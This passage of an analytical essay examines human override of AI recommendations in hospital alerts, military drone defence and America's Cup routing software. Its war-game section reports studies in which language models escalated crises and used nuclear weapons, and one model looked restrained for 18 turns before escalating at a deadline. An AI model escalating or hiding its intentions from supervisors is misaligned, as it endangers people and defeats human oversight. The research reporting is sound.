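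Htin proposes spreading responsibility more widely by having courts presume a developer negligent when its AI causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. Htin also argues that the burden of checking can approach infinity when an AI detects patterns in a scan that no human can see. This claim seems too strong, because a physician who cannot verify the pattern can often order another test. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty in AI advice.

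### Five levels of clinical delegation

The right to override means less once the software can act without waiting for approval. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). They classify each task and action separately because one product might only advise on drugs but send appointment reminders by itself. The sepsis examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from their article.

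| Level | Sepsis example | Does a person authorise each action? |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Displays the patient's temperature and blood pressure trends | The system proposes no action |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends a blood test | Yes, a clinician decides and places the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order and waits for confirmation | Yes |
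| A3: bounded delegated action | Orders the test itself, within set limits | No |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts tests and treatment as the patient changes | No |

Up to level A2, someone must approve each action before it affects a patient. At A2 that approval must be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a clinician who clicks "confirm" on fifty orders without reading them would not meet the standard. From A3 upwards, people set the limits in advance and can suspend the system if the conditions for using it are no longer met, but a patient may receive a test or treatment that nobody approved for that patient. Liu and Liu do not treat the higher levels as a goal, and think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate for some tasks.

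The alert that Beebe received seems to be at A1, and nH Predict, which forecasts a length of stay, at A0 or A1. Both are well below the point where human authorisation ends, yet staff in both cases said they could not freely depart from the output. A system's level depends mainly on who has formal authority to carry out an action. Liu and Liu also record how much the system influences decisions, but that influence does not determine the level. A hospital that relied on the level alone could therefore classify an alert as advisory when its nurses regard it as an order.

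### What a usable override needs

Time is the easiest condition to measure. The case manager with 27 patients had up to 40 in one recent week. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves an hour for each, including collecting records, running the algorithm, attending meetings and speaking to the family. Accepting the forecast takes almost no time, while challenging it means building a case for a physician, so understaffing makes overrides less likely even if nobody discourages them. Scientific American reports that nurses told New York City Council that some hospital systems were spending heavily on AI while their units remained understaffed.

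Staff also need to know why the system made its recommendation and which facts it used. naviHealth had published no studies of nH Predict's real-world performance, so an employee who doubted a forecast could not look up how often the system was wrong for similar patients. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth said it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

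Someone with the authority to override the AI has to be available when the decision is due. If a nurse needs a physician's approval, the nurse must be able to reach one before the protocol requires the blood test. If a case manager can only recommend a longer stay, the medical director has to read that recommendation in time. For urgent decisions, it may be better to let the frontline employee suspend the AI's recommendation for a few hours while someone senior reviews it.

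An employer can protect staff who override in good faith without excusing every override. UC Davis says it disciplines staff only for blatant departures from accepted care, which would be a reasonable standard if nurses knew about it and believed it. The employer should judge an override by what the employee knew at the time. It should be equally careful with targets, because a manager who sets a 1 percent limit on total overrides can discourage all of them without ever mentioning an individual one.

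Finally, an organisation needs a record of overrides and their results. Suppose a hospital follows up 1,000 patients whose sepsis alerts nurses overrode. If 5 had sepsis, the rate is 0.5 percent, which is below the 1 percent threshold, so the nurses are doing well and the hospital should consider adjusting the alert. If 30 had sepsis, the rate is 3 percent, so the nurses are overriding too often and need to know which signs they are missing. The hospital also has to check a sample of the alerts that nurses followed, because a log of overrides doesn't include alerts they should have overridden but didn't.

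Staff will give their honest reasons only if the record is not used against them. Lynch said naviHealth tracked appeals by case manager, and that a supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." The company could have used the same count to help find patients whose care was forecast to end too soon.

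## A commander supervising military drones

The commander in Paté-Cornell's military example may have only seconds to decide, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert usually has time to telephone a physician. An enemy attacks with autonomous drones, which find and strike targets without a person's approval. The commander's own drones are under human control, and the commander must choose whether to respond immediately or hold back. Paté-Cornell assumes the commander is senior enough to have to consider the effects on the whole country as well as on the battle.

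An immediate counterattack may save forces from destruction, but it may widen the war. Waiting allows time for a truce, another military option or a second look at the evidence, but it also lets the enemy strike again. A software fault in the enemy's drones may have caused the attack, and the commander would have little reason to suspect it.

An AI system could advise the commander, who might reasonably ignore it if it did not reflect their attitude to risk. It could also direct the drones itself, and the United States may one day have to decide whether to allow this in order to match an opponent's speed. If the system does direct the drones, Paté-Cornell wants the commander to be "on the loop", with the power to stop the attacks. She concedes that this power may leave the system "vulnerable and ineffective". An enemy could try to jam or forge the stop signal, and a system that waits for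 a person loses some of the speed it was built to provide.

### The cost of a pause

Suppose a warning system reports an attack and an AI recommends striking back at once. Let q be the probability that the alarm is false. Striking on a false alarm causes a loss of W, and pausing during a real attack causes an extra loss of D. If a pause always exposes a false alarm, the expected loss is q·W from striking at once and (1 − q)·D from pausing. Pausing is therefore better when

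q / (1 − q) > D / W

The following numbers are invented. A wrongful strike causes a loss of 500 units, and the loss from delay depends on how fast the enemy can do damage.

| Cost of delay, D | Pause if the chance of a false alarm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 16.7% |
| 250 | 33.3% |

If a commander thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the alarm is false, striking at once has an expected loss of 25. Against a slow attack with D = 10, pausing has an expected loss of 9.5, so the commander should pause. If the opponent's autonomous drones raise D to 100, pausing has an expected loss of 95, so the commander should strike. The evidence and the commander's judgment are the same in both cases, but the commander no longer has a reason to use the veto when the enemy is this fast.

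In practice, a pause does not expose every false alarm. If it exposes only half of them, the odds of a false alarm must be twice as high to justify pausing, which raises the threshold probability from 16.7 to 28.6 percent at D = 100. A shorter pause may be the best choice. Suppose a five-minute check exposes every false alarm but causes a loss of 100 if the threat is real, while a 30-second check exposes one in five and causes a loss of 10. With a 12 percent chance of a false alarm, the expected loss is 60 from striking at once, 88 from the long check and about 57 from the short one.

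A pause can also be worthwhile when the attack is real, because it may lead to a truce. If there is a 10 percent chance of a truce that would avoid a further loss of 600, the pause avoids a loss of 60 on average, and the net loss from pausing falls from 100 to 40. The threshold drops to 7.4 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a truce, the pause avoids an average loss of 120, which is more than the 100 lost by pausing, so the commander should wait even if the attack is certainly real. This argument is also weaker when attacks are fast, since diplomats need hours and an autonomous attack may be over in minutes.

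The value of q depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without one. About 91 percent of its alarms are false if attacks come on one day in 10,000, but only about 0.1 percent are if attacks come every other day. A veto is therefore most useful before a war or at its start, and much less useful by the two-hundredth drone in a long battle.

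A supervisor may also have too many targets to judge. If 60 drones arrive within a minute, a supervisor who must approve each response has one second per drone. The supervisor could still decide whether to start or stop the whole defence, but approving individual shots would be a formality.

### The commander's attitude to risk

The threshold in the table is for someone who is risk neutral. For a risk-averse commander with the exponential utility used for the coin toss and the biopsy, the right-hand side D/W becomes

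(e^(D/R) − 1) / (e^(W/R) − 1)

where R is the commander's risk tolerance. With D = 100, W = 500 and R = 250, the threshold falls from 16.7 to 7.1 percent. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent, a risk-neutral AI should recommend a strike and this commander should override it.

Risk aversion can favour striking over waiting. If a delay would let the enemy destroy a fleet, D might be 1,000, twice the loss from a wrongful strike. A risk-neutral commander should then pause only if the chance of a false alarm exceeds 67 percent, and a risk-averse commander only if it exceeds 89 percent. The risk-averse commander will accept more wrongful strikes to avoid the larger loss of the fleet. An instruction to build a "cautious" weapon is therefore incomplete until someone has decided which loss is worse.

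An army could set an attitude in advance, as some companies do, rather than rely on each commander's own. But a government might want a different attitude in a border incident than in a war for survival.

### A false missile warning in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

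Petrov's duty was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, who would have advised the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch anything, although people sometimes describe him as the man who refused to launch. He overrode the system's conclusion, and the decision about retaliation never reached the people who could have made it.

Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. That much doubt would justify a pause whenever delay would do less harm than a wrongful strike. Missiles from the United States take roughly half an hour to arrive, so he also had time to see whether radar would detect them. A commander facing drones launched from a few kilometres away might have equally good reasons for doubt but no time to check them.

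### Deterrence with and without a person

A commander's power to stop a weapon may affect whether the enemy attacks. Paté-Cornell thinks it is unclear whether fully autonomous drones would strengthen deterrence. An enemy who expects an immediate and accurate response may hesitate, but the drones may also start fights that a commander would have avoided or delayed. The enemy might also hack the drones, whereas people are difficult to hack.

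The case for automation is that a threat is easier to believe if nobody can call it off. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

But a veto need not weaken deterrence much. Suppose an enemy would gain 40 units from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. If it is risk-neutral, it will not attack as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40 percent. If the commander's veto reduces that chance from near certainty to 90 percent, the enemy should still expect a net loss from attacking. The veto becomes a serious weakness if the enemy expects to destroy the defending force while the commander decides, because little would be left to retaliate with. Hiding or dispersing the force would make waiting safer without removing the veto.

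If two countries both respond automatically and one strikes because of a false alarm, the other's sensors will detect a real attack, and checking them will only confirm it. The best chance to catch the mistake is therefore before the first strike.

### US policy and the drones already in use

Paté-Cornell overstates the US restriction on autonomous drones in writing that the country does not allow them in combat. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous drones outright or require a person to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains in a primer on the policy that human judgment can mean broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Sending tested and approved autonomous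 drones into a defined area for an hour might therefore comply.

The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that protect bases and ships from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption allows more automation where D, in the calculation above, is high. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, and contract terms that OpenAI published in early 2026 still cited that version.

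Anthropic, which develops Claude, sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September and that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

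Paté-Cornell also states that Turkey, Russia and Iran have used fully autonomous drones in combat. The public evidence for this is weaker than her wording suggests. In the best-known example, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's Turkish-backed government had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, but did not establish that one had selected its own target in any particular attack. The manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target.

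Some drones fly without a pilot but do not choose whom to attack. The basic version of Iran's Shahed, which Russia has used extensively against Ukraine, flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Activists campaigning against these weapons have little reason to understate their spread, so this is probably a fair summary of the public evidence.

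*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) reports that people in Ukraine still made most decisions to attack. A pilot typically watches video from the drone, finds a target and decides whether to strike it. On some drones, software can then follow the chosen target for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

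Under this arrangement, a person still chooses the target but may be unable to reverse that choice. If jamming cuts the link and a civilian then walks into view, the pilot can neither see the civilian nor order the drone to stop, so nobody is on the loop at the end of the attack.

### Language models in war games

An AI adviser's tendency towards escalation could matter as much as its knowledge of the battlefield. Researchers have studied this tendency by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games with eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. The games lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and the model could choose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear attacks. The researchers tested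 five models ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and averaged the scores across countries. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation during the games. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of about 156 percent, although the paper reports 256 percent. GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any scenario.

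A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training took about 20 nuclear actions per game. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training had evidently made a large difference, but Rivera and colleagues warn that others may be able to undo it. They also found sudden, hard-to-predict jumps in escalation, which would make it difficult for a supervisor to know when to intervene.

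In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared how AI models and human experts played a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state a team's actions. The models also could not account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which suggests that describing a commander to an AI adviser may not align it with that commander.

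Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are more recent but no longer the newest. In each of 21 games (329 turns in total), two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They acted simultaneously.

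In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the simulation then escalated to represent an accident. The models also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
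|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself, but the last column includes them. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against a rival when there was no deadline, but it used them in every game when there was one. In one crisis, it appeared restrained for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. A human supervisor who had watched the same 18 turns might have made the same wrong prediction.

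Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome, but he had no access to the training and could not test this directly. The deadlines also came with different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a military that tests an AI adviser only in unhurried exercises could badly misjudge how it will behave in the kind of crisis Paté-Cornell describes.

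The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender. Their most accommodating action, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks. An AI adviser that behaves this way might leave out a truce that a commander would want to consider, so the commander may need to add options as well as choose among those on the screen.

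The game's rules explain some of this behaviour. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing its role well or playing to win. No human group played the same game for comparison, and the percentages are rough because there were only 21 games. The differences between models under the same rules are better evidence about the models than the overall amount of nuclear use.

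None of these experiments put a person in charge of the AI, so they can show that a model's advice may be too aggressive or change abruptly, but not whether a commander would notice and reject it. Rivera and colleagues worry that decision-makers who rely on such advice will carry it out with little deliberation, leaving the model effectively in charge. That would be automation bias with far larger consequences than in the heart-sound experiment.

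### What war games can teach a commander

Paté-Cornell expects commanders to base their overrides partly on what they have learned from war games. In a game, unlike in combat, the organisers know which alarms were false, so they can tell a commander how often a pause was justified.

Suppose an exercise includes 200 alarms, of which 20 are false, with D = 100 and W = 500 as before. The false alarms make up 10 percent, which is below the 16.7 percent threshold, so always striking loses less than always pausing (10,000 units compared with 18,000). But a commander who pauses on 15 of the false alarms and only 30 of the real ones loses 5,500, less than under either fixed policy. The commander's doubts are valuable because a third of the alarms that prompted a pause were false.

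Another commander might pause on 10 of the false alarms and 90 of the real ones. This commander loses 14,000 units and would have done better to follow the AI every time. Both commanders might feel equally sure of their instincts, and neither could easily learn from real combat who was right. A military could use such records to decide which commanders should have a veto and what further training they need.

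Exercises could also measure how long a check takes and how many false alarms it exposes. Commanders could practise with an AI adviser both with and without a deadline, and learn which of its behaviours change. They could rehearse with a stop signal that fails, so that they know what the drones will do if an order does not get through.

What commanders learn depends on how realistic the exercise is. If every alarm in training is real, they will learn that pausing is always a mistake. They might then follow a bad warning in combat, such as those that preceded the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. If half the alarms are false, commanders may learn to wait too long. Organisers can include extra false alarms to let commanders practise recognising them, but should then explain how rare they expect false alarms to be in the field.

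Heavy use of computers may also distort the lessons. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery (2021), who found that war games with more automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery attributes this to players' need to feel the weight of their decisions, which abstract simulations make harder. A commander who has practised only against software might become quicker at recognising false alarms but too ready to strike when an alarm is real.

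### The UN conference of November 2026

Pausing to consider a veto is riskier for a commander when the opponent's drones can act without one. An international rule that kept people in control on both sides could therefore make pausing less risky for everyone. Countries discussed such a rule in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states.

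According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Member states will wait until the text is drafted to decide whether it should be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Supporters argued that governments had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting negotiations or open to them.

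The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against national defence. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement that most others supported.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text weakened during the last night of the conference. At about 2 a.m., it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist and ABC News also report that the conference replaced a commitment to binding rules with further talks.

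The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". That phrase appears to set a higher standard than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive. Read strictly, it would mean that a person needs enough time and information to refuse a particular attack, while a commander's earlier decision to send the drones could satisfy the US wording.

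In the invented example, a rule that both sides obeyed might reduce the harm caused by delay from 100 to 10, and a commander could then justify pausing over a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. But a country that obeyed the rule while its opponent secretly broke it would still face the greater harm. Compliance would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only in its software.

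## A racing skipper with tactical and routing software

A skipper who makes a bad decision usually loses far less than a commander under attack, and researchers can easily simulate thousands of races, so sailing is one of the few settings where they can test whether a different attitude to risk improves the result. In Paté-Cornell's example, an AI system recommends a change of course or sail trim, and the skipper must decide whether to follow it or carry on as planned. The skipper may suspect a faulty sensor, notice a change in the wind that the system did not predict, or have to avoid another boat near a buoy. Their willingness to take risks may also change during the race, for instance if a rival proves unexpectedly fast.

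### How the software finds a route

Routing software uses a wind forecast and a table of boat speeds to search for the fastest route. The table, called a polar, lists the boat's speed at each angle to the wind and in each wind strength.

A sailing boat cannot head straight into the wind, so it has to zigzag to reach an upwind buoy (a "mark"). Each turn through the wind, called a tack, slows it for several seconds. Sailing closer to the wind shortens the distance but reduces the speed. For example, a boat might do 8 knots at 35 degrees to the wind, 10 knots at 45 degrees and 11 knots at 55 degrees. Its progress towards the wind is its speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle, which gives 6.6, 7.1 and 6.3 knots. The boat therefore gets upwind fastest at 45 degrees, although it moves faster through the water at 55.

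In a steady wind, the best route has as few tacks as possible. If the wind will shift left during the leg, the boat should go left first and tack later, because the new wind will then let it point more directly at the mark. A skipper who knew the future wind could plan the whole route at the start. Since nobody does, the software needs a policy that gives an action at each point for each wind the boat might meet there.

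For ocean passages, programs commonly work forwards from the boat. They calculate every place it could reach in, say, an hour, then every place it could reach from those in another hour, and so on until a path reaches the destination. On a short course, they can work backwards from the mark, as described below.

### Why the fastest route on average can lose

The America's Cup is a match race between two boats, and winning by one second is as good as winning by five minutes. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0, a route's expected utility is the probability of winning with it. The route's average finishing time matters only as far as it affects that probability.

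Suppose a skipper can choose between a safe route close to the rival and a bold one towards the far side of the course. The bold route is 20 seconds slower on average but much less predictable. The final gap between the boats has a standard deviation of 60 seconds on the bold route and 10 seconds on the safe one. These numbers are invented. If the gap is normally distributed, the chances of winning are as follows.

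| Position before the choice | Safe route | Bold route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds behind | 2% | 25% |
| 10 seconds behind | 16% | 31% |
| Level | 50% | 37% |
| 20 seconds ahead | 98% | 50% |

A skipper who is 20 seconds behind should choose the bold route, although it will probably make the boat finish later. A skipper who is 20 seconds ahead would risk an almost certain win by choosing it. The break-even point is about 4 seconds behind. No single risk tolerance R describes this skipper, who wants to avoid uncertainty when ahead and seek it when behind.

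Crews also reason this way before the start. ABC News' *Tech clash at America's Cup* quotes advice from the 2024 contest that a crew expecting to be 10 percent slower around the course has to "make it high stakes on the start".

### A simulated race against a boat that minimises its average time

In *On risk attitude and optimal yacht racing tactics*, Tagliaferri, Philpott and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on an upwind leg 4,000 metres wide and 6,000 metres long, about the length of the 2013 America's Cup course. They divided the leg into 400 steps of 15 metres, each taking a boat about three seconds. At every step, the program calculates whether the boat should tack or carry on.

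The wind speed stays constant, but the direction can take any of 19 values, five degrees apart, up to 45 degrees either side of the average. The direction changes randomly as a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next direction depend only on the current one. The researchers estimated these probabilities from wind measurements on a Newcastle University research vessel by counting how often one direction followed another. The wind usually kept its direction, and when it had swung away from the average, it was more likely to swing back than to go further.

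The program then uses dynamic programming, which solves a long series of decisions by starting with the last one. At the mark, the remaining time is zero. One step earlier, the program calculates the expected time to the mark from every position, for every wind direction and on either tack. It uses those results for the step before, and continues back to the start line. At each point, the expected remaining time T is the smaller of two numbers:

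T = min(F for the same tack, τ + F for the other tack)

F = t + Σ Pⱼₖ·Tₖ

Here τ is the time lost by tacking and t is the time needed to sail the next step. Pⱼₖ is the probability that the wind changes from its present direction j to direction k, and Tₖ is the expected time from the next position if it does. The program chooses the next position that minimizes F. The finished policy covers roughly 300,000 combinations of position, wind and tack, so the boat has an instruction however the wind changes.

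Tagliaferri and colleagues represented attitudes to risk by changing the probabilities of wind shifts. A cautious skipper acts as if bad shifts were more likely than they are, and a bold skipper acts as if good ones were. The program uses the worst set of probabilities from a permitted range for a cautious skipper and the best set for a bold one.

A small example shows how this changes a decision. Suppose that tacking now will bring the boat to the mark in exactly 100 seconds. Carrying on will take 80 seconds if the wind shifts favourably, which has a true probability of 50 percent. Otherwise it will take 115 seconds in one situation and 125 in another.

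| Probability of a good shift that the program uses | Average time if a bad result takes 115 s | Average time if a bad result takes 125 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (cautious) | 101 s | 107 s |
| 50% (neutral) | 97.5 s | 102.5 s |
| 60% (bold) | 94 s | 98 s |

All three programs have the same information about the wind. In the first situation, the neutral program carries on and the cautious one tacks. In the second, the neutral program tacks and the bold one carries on.

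The sailing model distorts the probabilities, whereas Paté-Cornell changes the utility function. Distorting the probabilities is convenient for computing but could confuse a skipper. If the bold program displayed "60 percent chance of a good shift", the skipper would read a preference as a forecast, as a physician might with the weighted X-ray model. An onboard display should therefore show the undistorted probability beside the recommendation.

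### Slower on average, but more wins

The researchers first compared fixed attitudes to risk and found that a boat that was always cautious or always bold won fewer races than one that minimised its expected time. This fits the earlier table, in which boldness hurts a boat that is level or ahead. Caution does little for a boat that is already losing.

They then let one boat change its attitude to risk during the race. Boat A always minimised its expected time. Boat B did the same while the race was close, but switched to the bold policy when it was more than 15 seconds behind and to the cautious one when it was more than 20 seconds ahead. The boats had the same wind when they were less than 10 metres apart, independent winds when they were more than 100 metres apart, and a mixture in between. A trailing boat that moved away from the leader was therefore as likely to find worse wind as better.

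Boat B won about 63 percent of the races, although it reached the mark an average of 16 seconds later than A. It won by small margins and sometimes lost by large ones, in very rare cases by about 400 seconds. For example, if its average winning margin had been 20 seconds, its average losing margin would have been about 77. A designer who looked only at average times would have rejected the policy that won more often.

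The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the paper gives the number of races as both 4,000 and 5,000 and its standard error of 0.35 percentage points looks too small. For 5,000 races, the standard error should be about 0.7 points, which would still put the true share of wins between roughly 61.6 and 64.4 percent.

In another 1,000 simulated races, a third boat sailed with perfect knowledge of the future wind. It beat A by 133 seconds on average and B by 149. A lost about eight times as much time by lacking that knowledge as B lost by changing its attitude to risk. A skipper with a better forecast than the rival's has less need to gamble.

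### What the model leaves out

In the model, Boat B's opponent never responds. In a real match race, a leading boat tries to "cover" the trailing one by staying between it and the mark, where the leader's sails also leave slower, turbulent air for the boat behind. If the trailing boat heads for the far side of the course, the leader can follow and deny it a different wind. The model leaves out covering, disturbed air, collisions and tidal current, and it gives both boats the same speed and equally skilled crews.

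The opponent's lack of response matters most when interpreting the 63 percent win rate. If two identical boats both used the best possible policy, neither could expect to win more than half the races. The experiment shows that an opponent can exploit a policy of minimising average time, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a crew would gain against a good rival who knew the same tactics.

*Development of a routing software for inshore match races* (Tagliaferri and Viola, 2016) describes a program whose simulated boats obey right-of-way rules, keep a safe distance and slow down in each other's disturbed air. In one simulated leg, the trailing boat is stuck in disturbed air because it is too close to the leader to tack. When the leader turns, the trailing boat waits a little longer to tack into clear wind. The program assumes that neither crew would slow itself down just to slow the other,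 so it leaves out much of what makes covering effective.

The newer program also uses a neural network to forecast the wind during the race from measurements taken on the boat. The thesis *Dynamic yacht strategy optimisation* reports that such networks were better than simpler statistical methods at predicting the wind a few seconds ahead. In tests with wind recorded at the 2013 America's Cup, a boat using the forecast finished upwind legs an average of 10.7 seconds behind one with perfect knowledge of the wind. In the worst case, a wrong forecast led to an extra tack and a loss of 38 seconds. The network was trained on wind from the same event, so it might do less well elsewhere.

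Tagliaferri and Viola raised the share of wins to 74 percent by making the policy bolder and switching at a gap of 10 seconds instead of 15. They tried only a limited set of options, and the opponent still followed a fixed strategy of minimising its time. The program runs fast enough to use during a race, so a crew could in principle use it to update the advice as the gap changes.

### Giving the software the skipper's objective

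A skipper whose software minimises average time has to override it repeatedly. If the boat is 30 seconds behind the leader, the program will recommend much the same course as the leader's, and the boat will probably stay behind all the way to the mark. The skipper has to recognise that the advice no longer helps the boat win, then work out an alternative without the program.

If the software is given the gap and is set to maximise the probability of winning, it will recommend a bolder course by itself. The skipper no longer has to correct for a mismatch in preferences, and the share of advice that is wrong for this skipper (a, in the earlier formula for V) falls. This works well in a match race because the objective is simple, whereas few patients could express what they want from an operation as a single yes-or-no result.

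The skipper may still have information that the program lacks. The skipper may see a dark patch on the water, which can reveal a gust the instruments have not yet measured, or notice the rival's crew struggling with a torn sail. But if the program already accounts for how far behind the boat is, the skipper should not choose a bolder course merely because the boat is behind, since that would count the same reason twice.

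Even "win the race" can be too narrow an objective. The America's Cup is a series, and a manoeuvre that gives a 5 percent better chance of winning today may be a bad idea if it could break the boat and lose the team the next two races. Tagliaferri and colleagues mention a related problem in fleet races, where many boats compete and points usually depend on finishing order. A skipper in fourth place may focus on staying ahead of the boat in fifth and care little about the time gap to the winner.

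### Alinghi's onboard adviser

The Swiss team Alinghi had software that gave its navigator recommendations during races. *Stochastic optimization of sailing trajectories in an upwind regatta*, by Dalang, Dumas and Vinckenbosch, describes how researchers in Lausanne built it. A journal article with the same title reports that the team used it in the 2007 America's Cup.

Teams could communicate with the outside world only until five minutes before the start. On race mornings, the researchers used wind measurements to classify the day's wind variability as low, medium or high. In the last minutes before the cut-off, they tried to judge whether the wind was turning left or right, and by how much. Computers had already worked out the best action for every position on a grid and every wind in the model. On board, the system took live readings and looked up the corresponding action.

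The system showed the navigator the recommended action and how much better it was than the alternatives. It also estimated how far one boat was ahead of the other and gave advance notice of likely changes of course. The comparison with the alternatives is especially useful to a navigator considering an override, because a bare instruction to tack does not show how much time staying on the present tack would lose. If the loss would be only 2 seconds, a faint suspicion about the wind may be reason enough to stay, but if it would be 40, the navigator needs much stronger evidence.

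The advice, like the later models, depended on a simplified wind. Dalang and colleagues found that even a wind that jumps between only two directions leads to a complex mathematical problem. *An Optimal Control Problem Arising in Sailboat Trajectory Optimization* (Ciccarella, Dalang and Vinckenbosch, 2024) still uses a wind of constant speed whose direction drifts at random. A navigator who sees the wind do something the model does not allow, such as drop suddenly on one side of the course, has good reason to doubt the recommendation.

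### Did an AI advise Team New Zealand's skipper in 2024?

Paté-Cornell presents Emirates Team New Zealand's victory in October 2024 as evidence of the value of a superior AI system. She says the team used AI to design the boat and to advise the skipper during the race, and she calls the onboard system "autonomous". The use of AI in design is well supported, but its use as an adviser during the race is doubtful.

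Two of the three sources she cites for the team's victory and its boat date from March 2021, more than three years before the race. One of them, Sail-World's *Emirates Team NZ use Artificial Intelligence to find the fastest way*, describes a "digital twin", software that sails a simulated copy of the boat. McKinsey, the consulting firm that built it, gives the same account in *Flying across the sea, propelled by AI*. The team wanted to test designs for its hydrofoils, the underwater wings that lift the hull into the air. Testing in the simulator had required several sailors at once, but they were often training or travelling. The AI could run the simulator without them, day and night.

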